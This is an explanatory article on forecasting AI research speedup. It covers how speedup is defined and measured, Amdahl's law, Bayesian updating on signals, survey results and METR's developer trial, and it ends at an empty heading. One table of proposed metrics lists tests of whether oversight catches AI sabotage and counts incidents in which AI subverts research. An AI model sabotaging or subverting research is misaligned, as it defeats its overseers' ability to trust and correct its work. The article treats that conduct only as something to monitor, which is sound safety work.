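# When to raise or lower a forecast of AI research speedup before its deadline

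## What a forecast of AI research speedup claims

Forecasters define AI research speedup as the pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a named earlier period. At a speedup of 2x, one year brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period. People have speculated about machines that improve themselves since at least the 1960s, but the question became practical when AI companies began to use their own models to write code, run experiments and grade training data for the next models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on the subject held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers from the leading companies said that such use was already widespread, and most participants expected it to grow. Participants disagreed about whether progress would then accelerate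 or level off.

Forecasts express that disagreement as a factor, a date and a probability. Readers most often misunderstand the factor, because people who study AI research use "speedup" for several different quantities.

### Four quantities under one name

These quantities can differ widely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw private data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for its review *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while its models' benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both figures can be roughly right because they measure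 different things.

Time saved on a task, the narrowest of the four, is the hours a job takes without AI divided by the hours it takes with AI. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) asked separately about "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, and "value", meaning what the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable. Speed and value can differ because people with AI take on jobs they would never have done by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from his own workplace, such as redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. A 20-fold time saving on such work adds little value. Measuring the hours has also become harder. METR (2026) distrusted the time records in its newer experiment with software developers because some of them ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own) at the same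 time.

Output per researcher is a broader quantity, usually measured as "uplift", which is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes two versions. A "serial labor acceleration" of 4x means that a company would value its AI tools as much as having its staff do everything four times as fast without them, including meetings and thinking. A "parallel labor acceleration" of 4x means that it would value the tools as much as having four times as many similar employees, which is worth much less than a fourfold increase in speed. Anthropic had reported a 4x productivity uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, but Greenblatt could not tell which version the company meant. He guessed that the serial acceleration was about 1.55x. If he had believed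 it was 4x, he would have cut his median forecast of the time until Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

Speedup can also be measured by the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is how quickly better training methods reduce the compute (processing power, counted in elementary operations, or FLOP) a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose the compute required used to halve every year and now falls to a quarter every year. It now halves twice a year instead of once, so the speedup is 2x. These halvings are hard to count because the same invention yields a different efficiency gain depending on the size of the training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer, the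 design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

Developers also combine better methods and more hardware into a single number, effective compute, which is the compute they would need to match a newer model using older algorithms. Some companies look at how much compute it takes to reach a fixed training loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. If a company triples its training compute in a year and makes its methods nine times as efficient, its effective compute grows 27-fold, or by three factors of three, two of which come from the methods. This matches the split that Greenblatt assumes for present-day progress, about two-thirds from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If the methods instead advance at double the pace, 81-fold in a year, while hardware still triples, effective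 compute grows 243-fold, or by five factors of three. Because five factors is 1.67 times three, a 2x speedup in algorithms speeds up AI progress as a whole by 1.67x.

Growth of model capability is how quickly finished models improve, measured as the slope of a test score over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. A slope twice as steep means capability is growing twice as fast only if each point on the scale represents an equal gain in capability, which depends on how its makers designed the index.

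Whether a forecast implies a 2x speedup depends on the quantity measured. In July 2026 Kwa guessed that researcher output at Anthropic might reach about 3.5 times its level without AI within the next year or so, and that the overall pace of research and development (R&D) would then be about 2x. With Greenblatt's split, a 2x pace in algorithms gives 1.67x for AI progress including training compute. On these figures, Anthropic would comfortably reach 2x in output per researcher, roughly reach it in the pace of research, and fall short of it in overall progress.

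The other concerns algorithmic efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once companies deploy AI that can fully automate AI research, software progress would be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If software accounted for two-thirds of the growth in effective compute in that period and hardware growth stayed the same, the median estimate would make effective compute grow about 5.7 times as fast. A forecaster who used 8x for overall progress would therefore overstate the speedup implied by Forethought's estimate by about 40%.

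### Quantity, baseline, cause and deadline

A forecast that names its quantity still needs a baseline period, the earlier stretch whose pace counts as 1x. AI companies' safety rules vary widely in this choice. Anthropic's threshold, as Chan and colleagues quote it, is the compression of "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement concerns output per researcher, comparing a model's effect with that of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that could significantly accelerate AI development, but doesn't specify a factor. The choice of baseline alone can decide how a question resolves. If a company's pace had risen by half between 2018–2024 and 2025, and then doubled, its speedup would be 2x relative to 2025 but 3x relative to 2018–2024.

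A forecast may count any research speedup, or only the AI-attributable speedup, which excludes gains from more compute, staff or data. Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview referred to a sustained, AI-attributable doubling. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher output reached 3.5x, research would move about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's own contribution would only just have reached 2x.

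People who agree on the total speedup can still disagree about how much of it to attribute to AI. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that AI's share drops below half if that purchase is counted separately. If the total is 2x and the shares divide the extra pace, 80% means an AI-attributable speedup of 1.8x, and anything below half means less than 1.5x. Because AI gave the company its reason to buy the compute, a forecaster has to decide in advance whether to credit that compute to AI or to hardware. No later measurement will settle the question.

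Last, the forecast needs resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding whether it came true by the deadline. The rule should say who judges, on which data, and whether a brief burst of progress is enough. It should also separate the date of the event from the date of the evidence. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR differed with Anthropic on the crossing but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A question with a September deadline could have been resolved as "no" two months before this evidence for "yes" appeared.

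### Why a large gain on tasks becomes a small gain in pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, AI makes half of the work ten times faster, and the other half stays as it was. The first 50 hours shrink to 5, the project takes 55, and the team finishes 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8x. Infinitely fast AI on that half would give only 2x, because the other 50 hours remain. This rule is known as Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues name one of their scenarios after it. In that scenario, AI takes over coding and running experiments, people still have to think up new research programmes, and the pace settles at a level people can manage.

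Under this formula, the speedup rises much more steeply as AI's share of the work nears 100%. If AI does its share 100 times faster, research as a whole goes about 9 times as fast when that share is 90%, and about 50 times as fast when it is 99%. A forecaster who has watched the share climb for years with modest effects on pace could therefore badly underestimate the effect of the last few percentage points. Forecasters could also overestimate the speedup. In the workshop's "expanding pie" scenario, researchers keep discovering that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so the remaining share never shrinks to nothing.

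Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but people who can code ten times faster may code more and solve by brute force what they once solved by careful thought. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, no substitution is possible, and the economists' formula reduces to Amdahl's. For the example above (half the work, ten times faster), an elasticity of one gives 10^0.5, or 3.2x, and an elasticity of two gives 5.5x. The same measured gain on tasks could therefore mean an uplift anywhere from under 2x to over 5x.

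Kwa narrows this down using a figure from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing could substitute for the other half, code output could at most double, so the strict form of Amdahl's law cannot describe a company where it rose eightfold. Kwa then computes the uplift that fits an eightfold rise and finds that it hardly depends on the elasticity. The uplift is 2.75x at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.83x at one and 2.91x at two. With high substitution, the rise implies that researchers shifted their hours into coding and gained less per hour, whereas with low substitution it implies a very large gain per hour on work that mattered less. These effects nearly cancel when output has grown about eightfold.

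The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's experiment of early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per issue when they could use AI. If Anthropic now writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is near the middle of that range, Kwa's more cautious model gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. That model assumes AI helps less with high-stakes code. The uplift would be lower still if some of the added code was not much needed. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

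An uplift of 2.5x for the researchers is still not a 2.5x pace of research. Ideas about AI need testing, the tests run on computers, and a team that thinks up experiments twice as fast will wait in the queue for hardware that has not doubled. The simplest way to write this down is

pace = uplift^a, with a below 1.

The value a is the percentage by which the pace of research rises when uplift rises by one percent and compute stays the same. If a were 1, the pace would rise in proportion to uplift, and if it were 0, the pace would depend on compute alone. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, puts a at about 0.55 and assigns the remaining 0.45 to experiment compute. Doubling uplift then multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by 1.46, and quadrupling it multiplies the pace by about 2.1. The conversion for Anthropic's code figure, with no correction for padding, is as follows.

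| Quantity | Multiple | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8x | Anthropic's report |
| Output per researcher | 2.8x | 8^0.5 |
| Pace of algorithmic research | 1.8x | 2.83^0.55 |
| Pace of AI progress, training compute included | 1.5x | 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 |

Nobody has measured the exponent *a* well. Greenblatt regards 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too, and across that range a 4x uplift speeds up algorithmic research by anywhere from 1.5x to 2.6x. Estimates of the uplift needed to double overall AI progress vary even more. Greenblatt's constants require about 5.3x. As he understands the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it requires about 8x. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which means about 40x if the observed figure was its reported 4x. Greenblatt strongly doubts that number.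 People who accept the same productivity survey could therefore still disagree about whether a doubling was near, depending on whether they hold Anthropic's view or Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue for a stronger effect of labour without using exponents. They ask the reader to imagine a laboratory with today's total compute but far fewer researchers and much less calendar time. Anyone who expects that laboratory to make substantially less algorithmic progress should expect a laboratory with many fast automated researchers to make substantially more. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but weaker about its size, since a shortage of researchers can slow progress a great deal even where a surplus would speed it up only a little. Both formulas are also incomplete. Greenblatt's describes research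 effort at one moment and leaves out the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* considers another factor that could slow progress, the time it takes to train each new system.

### What there is to measure, and when it moves

Since no single number measures all this, two groups listed in early 2026 what companies and outsiders could track. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics in four categories.

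| Group | What to track | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on AI research tasks; AI alone against people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute efficiency | Scores on research tasks lead; efficiency records progress already made |
| Survey | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Mostly lag |
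| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; incidents in which AI subverts research | Lag |
| Organisational | Headcount and spread of performance; division of compute between uses; compute's share of R&D spending; what AI may do without approval | Mostly lag |

Four of the fourteen metrics (the sabotage tests, the misalignment tests, the defects and the incidents) concern human oversight and carry little information about speed. Most of the others measure how far companies have automated their research, which is a cause of speedup rather than speedup itself. Compute efficiency is the only metric that tracks the pace of progress directly, but it cannot separate AI's contribution from other causes. The paper recommends reading the metrics in combination. For instance, a rising share of compute for a company's internal AI agents might only reflect the company's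 growth, and comparing it with the compute used to serve customers helps show whether growth is the cause.

Toner and colleagues sort their indicators into three categories. The first covers broad capability: whether AI can complete tasks that take people a long time, handle "messy" tasks with vague goals and much context, and learn new facts and skills on the fly. The second is a series of benchmarks specific to AI research, rising from engineering through conducting experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so they suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. The third is evidence from inside the companies, such as spending, hiring, the size of the tasks people delegate to AI, the gap between internal and public models, changes in effective compute, and researchers' impressions.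 Participants marked changes in effective compute, researchers' impressions, and performance on long tasks as both especially valuable and feasible to collect immediately.

Capability metrics and benchmarks can rise before research speeds up, because AI has to be able to do a job before anyone hands it over. They are a poor guide to how far off the speedup is, since converting a score into a change in pace depends on s, k and a, which are all uncertain. Evidence from inside companies reflects real use but lags behind it. Some of it may even move the wrong way for a while. Headcount should fall as AI takes over research, but a company close to full automation might still be hiring, because people become more valuable while they are the remaining bottleneck. Toner and colleagues add that firms could sideline their staff well before dismissing anyone.

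A benchmark result can arrive early enough to change the probability of a forecast before its deadline, while time records, spending and efficiency figures are better suited to deciding afterwards whether the forecast came true. The CSET workshop also found that early evidence may not bring people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress closer to agreement. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, the first group sees limited general intelligence, while the second sees poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over another set of research tasks, the second group sees momentum, while the first replies that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

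## How far a signal should move a forecast

People who draw opposite conclusions from the same benchmark result usually disagree about how much more probable that result was if research is about to speed up than if it isn't. This quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a signal if the forecast event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't happen. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with a person's existing forecast to give a revised one.

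The rule is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the pace of research will double, and a laboratory then reports a result that is three times as likely if the doubling is coming as if it is not. The result triples the forecaster's odds, from 0.25 to 0.75. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the new forecast is 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

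| Old forecast | Ratio 1/3 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | 12% | 21% | 47% |
| 20% | 8% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 25% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

The number of percentage points a signal should move a forecast depends on the starting forecast. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a forecast of 50% by 25 points but a forecast of 8% by only 13. People with very different forecasts can still agree on the ratio, so it is better to debate the ratio than the change in points.

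Both probabilities in the ratio are guesses, and people tend to neglect the probability of seeing the signal if the speedup doesn't happen. Suppose an AI company's staff would be 90% likely to report large time savings if research is about to double in pace, and 60% likely if scarce compute is going to hold the pace down. The ratio is then 1.5, so their reports should raise a forecast of 20% only to 27%, even if the savings sound impressive.

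### A survey of conditional forecasts

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey run jointly with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. They estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, then estimated it again assuming AI had achieved a particular result.

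The event was a two-year period, ending before 2029, in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Six years of progress in two is a pace of 3x. Growth from any cause counts, including spending more on hardware. When an older model is compared with a newer one, the survey's definition assumes a team has had about three months to adapt the older algorithms to the larger scale. No single benchmark spans models that far apart, so a hypothetical panel of experts would judge by comparing the models' economic value.

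The median expert forecast was 20% and the median superforecaster forecast was 8%. When participants supposed that evaluations had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the expert median rose to 20.5% and the superforecaster median to 18%. The experts' odds rose from 0.250 to 0.258, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. The superforecasters' odds rose from 0.087 to 0.220, a ratio of about 2.5.

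In METR's interpretation, such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the two groups, and the gap between their medians did shrink from 12 points to 2.5. But nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters, while the experts' median barely changed. The experts may have already expected AI to win at month-long projects, or they may have thought that compute shortages would limit the pace whatever AI could do. Their median fits both explanations equally well.

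The implied ratios need caution because Bayes' rule applies to one person's beliefs, and the median of a group need not follow it. If three forecasters at 5%, 20% and 50% move to 19%, 20.5% and 90% on the same news, the median rises by only half a point, even though two of them updated by ratios of about 4.5 and 9. With eight answers, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so two people can determine it. METR calls the results only suggestive. On several questions the participants differed by orders of magnitude, and their written reasons indicate that some of them understood the concepts differently. METR's short description of the event, packing the three years up to GPT-5 into each year, may have added to the confusion, because those years were not necessarily as slow as 2018–2024.

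Other answers in the pilot suggest which signals might be stronger. The experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Moving a forecast from 20% to above 50% takes a likelihood ratio of more than 4. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even with that agreement. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text) was the part of AI development most likely to accelerate rapidly.

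### Results that forecasters already expect

Participants also considered RE-Bench, which AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes as seven open-ended machine-learning optimisation problems created by METR. Experts and superforecasters agreed that a score above human performance on these day-long tasks would be weak evidence about a threefold acceleration, because many of them expected AI to reach that score by 2027 anyway. One participant wrote that the score, roughly the average of the best human results, was close to the baseline scenario.

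A signal that a forecaster expects with probability q can multiply the forecast by at most 1/q, because the chance that the signal and the event both occur can't exceed the chance of the event alone. If the forecaster is 90% sure of the high score, its arrival can raise a 20% forecast to at most 22%. Its absence could move the forecast far more. Suppose the high score turns up in 99% of the cases where a threefold acceleration happens. The forecast then rises from 20% to 22% if the score arrives and falls to 2% if it doesn't.

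Some participants had other reasons for discounting RE-Bench, which would hold even if the high score came as a surprise. One thought the score was at least as likely as not, and noted that developers may train for a fixed set of tasks, even unintentionally, without producing skills that transfer. That makes the score more likely without a speedup, which moves the ratio towards 1. Another doubted that the tasks capture novelty and long-range planning, which matter a great deal in AI research.

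A forecaster has to compare a new result with what they expected before it came out, whereas news reports usually compare it with the previous record. Progress that stays on trend is no reason to raise a forecast that already assumed the trend. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 some model would complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A model that reached 3.5 hours would beat the record of 1.5 hours at the survey's launch, but it would hardly surprise that expert.

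### When the signal does not appear

A forecaster who would raise a forecast on seeing a signal must lower it if the signal fails to appear. Otherwise the forecast could only go up, and it should have started higher. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) builds its analysis on this property.

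Take a superforecaster with the median answers, 8% now and 18% if AI beats people at month-long research projects, and suppose this person sees a 30% chance of that result. Call the forecast without the result x. Then

8% = 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × x,

and x is about 3.7%. The absence of the signal has a likelihood ratio of its own, about 0.44, and more than halves the forecast.

The sum can also show that forecasts are inconsistent. If the result had a 40% chance, x would be 1.3%. If it had a chance above 44%, x would be negative, so 8%, 18% and an even chance of the result can't all be right. Someone who holds all three has to raise the 8%, lower the 18%, or give the result a lower chance.

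The forecast should fall gradually. If half of the 30% chance was assigned to the first half of 2027, the forecast should fall to about 6.2% after six months without a result, and the rest of the way by the end of the year if there is still none. The size of the fall should also depend on whether anyone ran the test. Month-long research projects are expensive to set up and grade, so if no organisation has run such a test, the lack of a result mostly reflects budgets. From the start, the forecaster's 30% should be the chance both that AI reaches the level and that somebody publishes a test showing it.

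### Deadlines and empty months

If an event could happen in any month, a forecast that it will happen by a deadline should fall as months pass without it, even if there is no bad news. For example, a forecaster might give Automated Coder a 40% chance of happening within 24 months. If the monthly chance is constant, it is about 2.1%. The chance that the event doesn't happen in 24 months is 60%, so the chance that it doesn't happen in the first 12 is the square root of 0.6, or about 77%. If the first year passes without the event, the forecast for the remaining 12 months should therefore be about 23%.

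That calculation lowers the forecast too much for anyone who expects the event to become more likely over time. A forecaster who thinks AI will keep improving will usually put most of the 40% in the second year. If the event is three times as likely in each month of the second year as in each month of the first, a first year without the event lowers the forecast only to 32%. If the event was impossible in the first year, the forecast stays at 40%.

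Uncertainty about the trend has the opposite effect. Suppose the forecaster's 40% is the average of two paths for AI that they consider equally likely: a fast one with a 70% chance over two years, and a slow one with a 10% chance. Twelve empty months make the slow path more credible, because an empty year is much more likely on that path. With a constant monthly chance on each path, the forecast falls to about 20%, a little below the 23% of the simple case. How far an empty year should lower the forecast therefore depends on assumptions that forecasters rarely write down, and that are easier to write down honestly before the year has passed.

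### The pace that remains necessary

Many speedup forecasts concern an average over a period, and for these a forecaster can calculate what the rest of the period must deliver. A threefold average over two years means six years' worth of baseline progress. If the first year runs at 2x, it supplies two of the six, and the second year has to supply four, a pace of 4x. In general, for this question,

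required pace = (6 − pace so far × years elapsed) / (2 − years elapsed).

| Pace so far | Required after 6 months | Required after 12 months | Required after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3.7x | 5x | 9x |
| 2x | 3.3x | 4x | 6x |
| 2.5x | 3.2x | 3.5x | 4.5x |

Years of progress can be added this way because each baseline year multiplies effective compute by the same factor. If that factor were 10, effective compute would have to grow a millionfold over the two years. A first year at 2x would produce hundredfold growth, leaving ten-thousandfold growth for the second.

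A first year at 2x does not have to lower the forecast, even though it is below the 3x average the event requires. If the pace doubles steadily each year, a two-year period that averages 3x begins at about 1.4x and ends at about 5.5x, and its first year averages 2x. A 2x year is therefore evidence for the event to someone who thought 1x was the most likely pace for that year, but evidence against it to someone whose forecast relied on an early jump to 3x that then levelled off. The table shows how much speedup is still needed, but the likelihood ratio has to come from comparing how probable the observed pace is on paths that would reach the required average and on paths that would not.

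In the pilot's question, forecasters could also choose among overlapping periods. The last one that ends before 2029 starts in January 2027. A slow 2026 therefore rules out little, because that last period excludes it, but a slow start to 2027 would fall inside every period still open. The constant monthly chance used in the previous calculation is a bad model for the pilot, because the question cannot resolve as "yes" until two whole years of fast progress have accumulated.

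The observed pace has to be expressed in the same quantity as the forecast, and relative to the same baseline, before it goes into the formula. METR's figure of 1.9x for Anthropic's benchmark scores uses a different quantity and a different baseline from the pilot's question.

### Counting one signal several times

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the signals are independent. Three independent signals with a ratio of 3 each have a joint ratio of 27, which raises a forecast from 20% to 87%. If all three are the same signal seen three times, the correct ratio is 3 and the forecast should rise only to 43%.

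Forecasters can easily mistake overlapping signals about AI for independent ones, because one new model can produce a higher benchmark score, a longer time horizon, enthusiastic staff, and press articles about all of them. Two signals are independent if, for a forecaster who already knew whether the speedup was coming, one would give no further help in predicting the other. The benchmark score and the staff's enthusiasm overlap because a capable model tends to produce both, whether or not research as a whole is about to accelerate.

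When signals partly overlap, each new one needs a ratio that accounts for what the forecaster has already seen. For the staff reports, that ratio is how much more probable they are, given the high score, if the speedup is coming than if it isn't. If the score has a ratio of 3, the staff reports 1.5, and a longer time horizon 1.2, the product is 5.4, which raises the forecast from 20% to 57%. These numbers are invented, but the forecast could fall anywhere between 43% and 87% depending on the overlap, so the overlap can matter more than the strength of any single signal. An article that only repeats an earlier report has a ratio of 1, and a doubtful report should have a ratio closer to 1 than a confirmed one.

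Forecasts with deadlines carry a less obvious risk of double counting. Suppose a year passes with neither the event nor any early sign of it. A forecaster who lowers the forecast once for the missing event and again for the missing sign has partly counted the same evidence twice. To avoid this, the adjustment for the missing sign should consider only scenarios in which the event has not yet happened.

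### How accurate forecasters revise

The largest body of evidence on how people revise forecasts comes from geopolitics. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions, such as whether a particular leader would leave office by a given date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between forecast and outcome and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The average forecaster in their core sample of 515 people made one initial forecast and one update per question, and moved by 20 percentage points per update. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points per update.

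Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were more accurate on questions that the researchers had held back for testing, with an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent updates. People who often re-entered their old number unchanged also did somewhat worse. Raising a 20% forecast by 11 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and raising it by 20 points corresponds to 2.7. The best forecasters evidently treated most news as fairly weak evidence.

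Forecasters who took small steps were more accurate mainly because they had good forecasts to begin with and could tell that little correction was necessary. It would be a mistake to make small steps a rule. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates shrunk to as little as 70% of their real size, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved accuracy slightly, by about 0.3%. Frequent updaters started no better than others, but they followed more news and became more accurate than the others as the question went on. An hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating made forecasters more accurate. It also made their steps about 12% smaller, although nobody had advised them to take smaller steps.

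It is uncertain how well this pattern applies to AI research. The median question in the tournament lasted 81 days, and the clues were often subtle. Atanasov and colleagues name clinical drug trials as a setting where the pattern might fail, because the data arrive in a few highly informative steps. A forecast of research speedup probably receives both kinds of evidence, with frequent benchmark scores and an occasional review based on a company's private data. Typical updates of 11 points suit the benchmark scores better than the reviews.

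Augenblick and Rabin offer a way to check a forecaster's revisions without knowing what the right revisions were. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16, and it falls to zero once the result is known. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16, the same as the fall in uncertainty.

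A forecast of 20% begins with an uncertainty of 0.16. Someone who goes from 20% to 40% and back, twice, has already made as much movement as that uncertainty justifies on average. They are no more certain than at the start, and the final move to 0% or 100% is still to come. A real sequence of surprises can produce one such episode, but a person who does this on question after question is probably overreacting. Augenblick and Rabin compared movement with the fall in uncertainty for over 3,400 forecasters and 291 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall justified. The excess was a stable trait of individuals, especially among those who made many forecasts.

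This seems to clash with the finding that slightly larger updates would have improved accuracy, especially since both data sets come from the same series of tournaments. Atanasov and colleagues also ran the movement test and found too much volatility on average, with only the small-step forecasters at the right level. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may reconcile the two findings. In a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. Forecasters with that tendency would move too much on minor news and too little on decisive news. If this holds for AI as well, the forecaster should give less weight to the weekly benchmark result and be readier to make a large move after a rare, well-designed measurement.

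### Choosing signals in advance

Forecasters can reduce both errors by deciding beforehand what to watch and what each outcome would mean. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for this at FRI. They asked three superforecasters and 21 specialists in AI and existential risk which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened and if it didn't.

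The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, meaning the average size of the update a forecaster can expect, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A signal that would move the forecast a lot still scores low if it almost certainly won't occur. In the example of the month-long projects, a 30% chance of a 10-point rise and a 70% chance of a 4.3-point fall give an expected movement of 6 points. A signal with a 3% chance of occurring that would lift the forecast from 8% to 60% has an expected movement of only about 3 points.

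Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison is based on quick judgements by eight people about very small probabilities, and McCaslin and colleagues describe the method as labour-intensive. They also found that a group's average update sometimes differs considerably from its members' updates, a problem shared by the medians in METR's pilot. The approach should suit research speedup better than extinction, because forecasters will find out within a few years whether they were right.

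Forecasters who state how far a result would move their forecast are only predicting their own reaction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared such predictions with the result of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. Before seeing the outcome, 77 superforecasters and specialists predicted it and stated how different outcomes would affect their forecast of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to language models to complete the core tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. In the trial, about 5% of the novices with language models and 7% of those with only the internet completed them.

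Most respondents had been clearly wrong about the trial, yet among the 65 who answered again, the median forecast of an outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them did not change their forecast, and nine raised it. This could be underreaction, or it could be correct, since the risk of an outbreak depends on much besides the skills of novices in mid-2025. A very surprising result may also be almost equally surprising whether or not an outbreak is coming, in which case it should barely change the forecast. The same respondents did consider such trials relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the assisted group and 5% of the others succeeded, their median forecast rose to 0.7%.

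## Experiments and field studies of people working with AI

Randomised trials can also measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The best-known one surprised almost everyone who had predicted its result.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. The trial covered 246 jobs, averaging two hours each.

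Developers described each job before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a job. Many earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which can rise without productivity improving if AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

Developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The central estimate corresponds to 0.84 times their speed without AI.

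The slowdown finding applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers' excessive optimism about AI, their close knowledge of their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, AI's unreliability (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and its lack of information about unwritten project conventions. Several of these conditions are absent from small projects started from scratch, which Becker and colleagues said AI might speed up substantially.

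### The gap between felt and measured productivity

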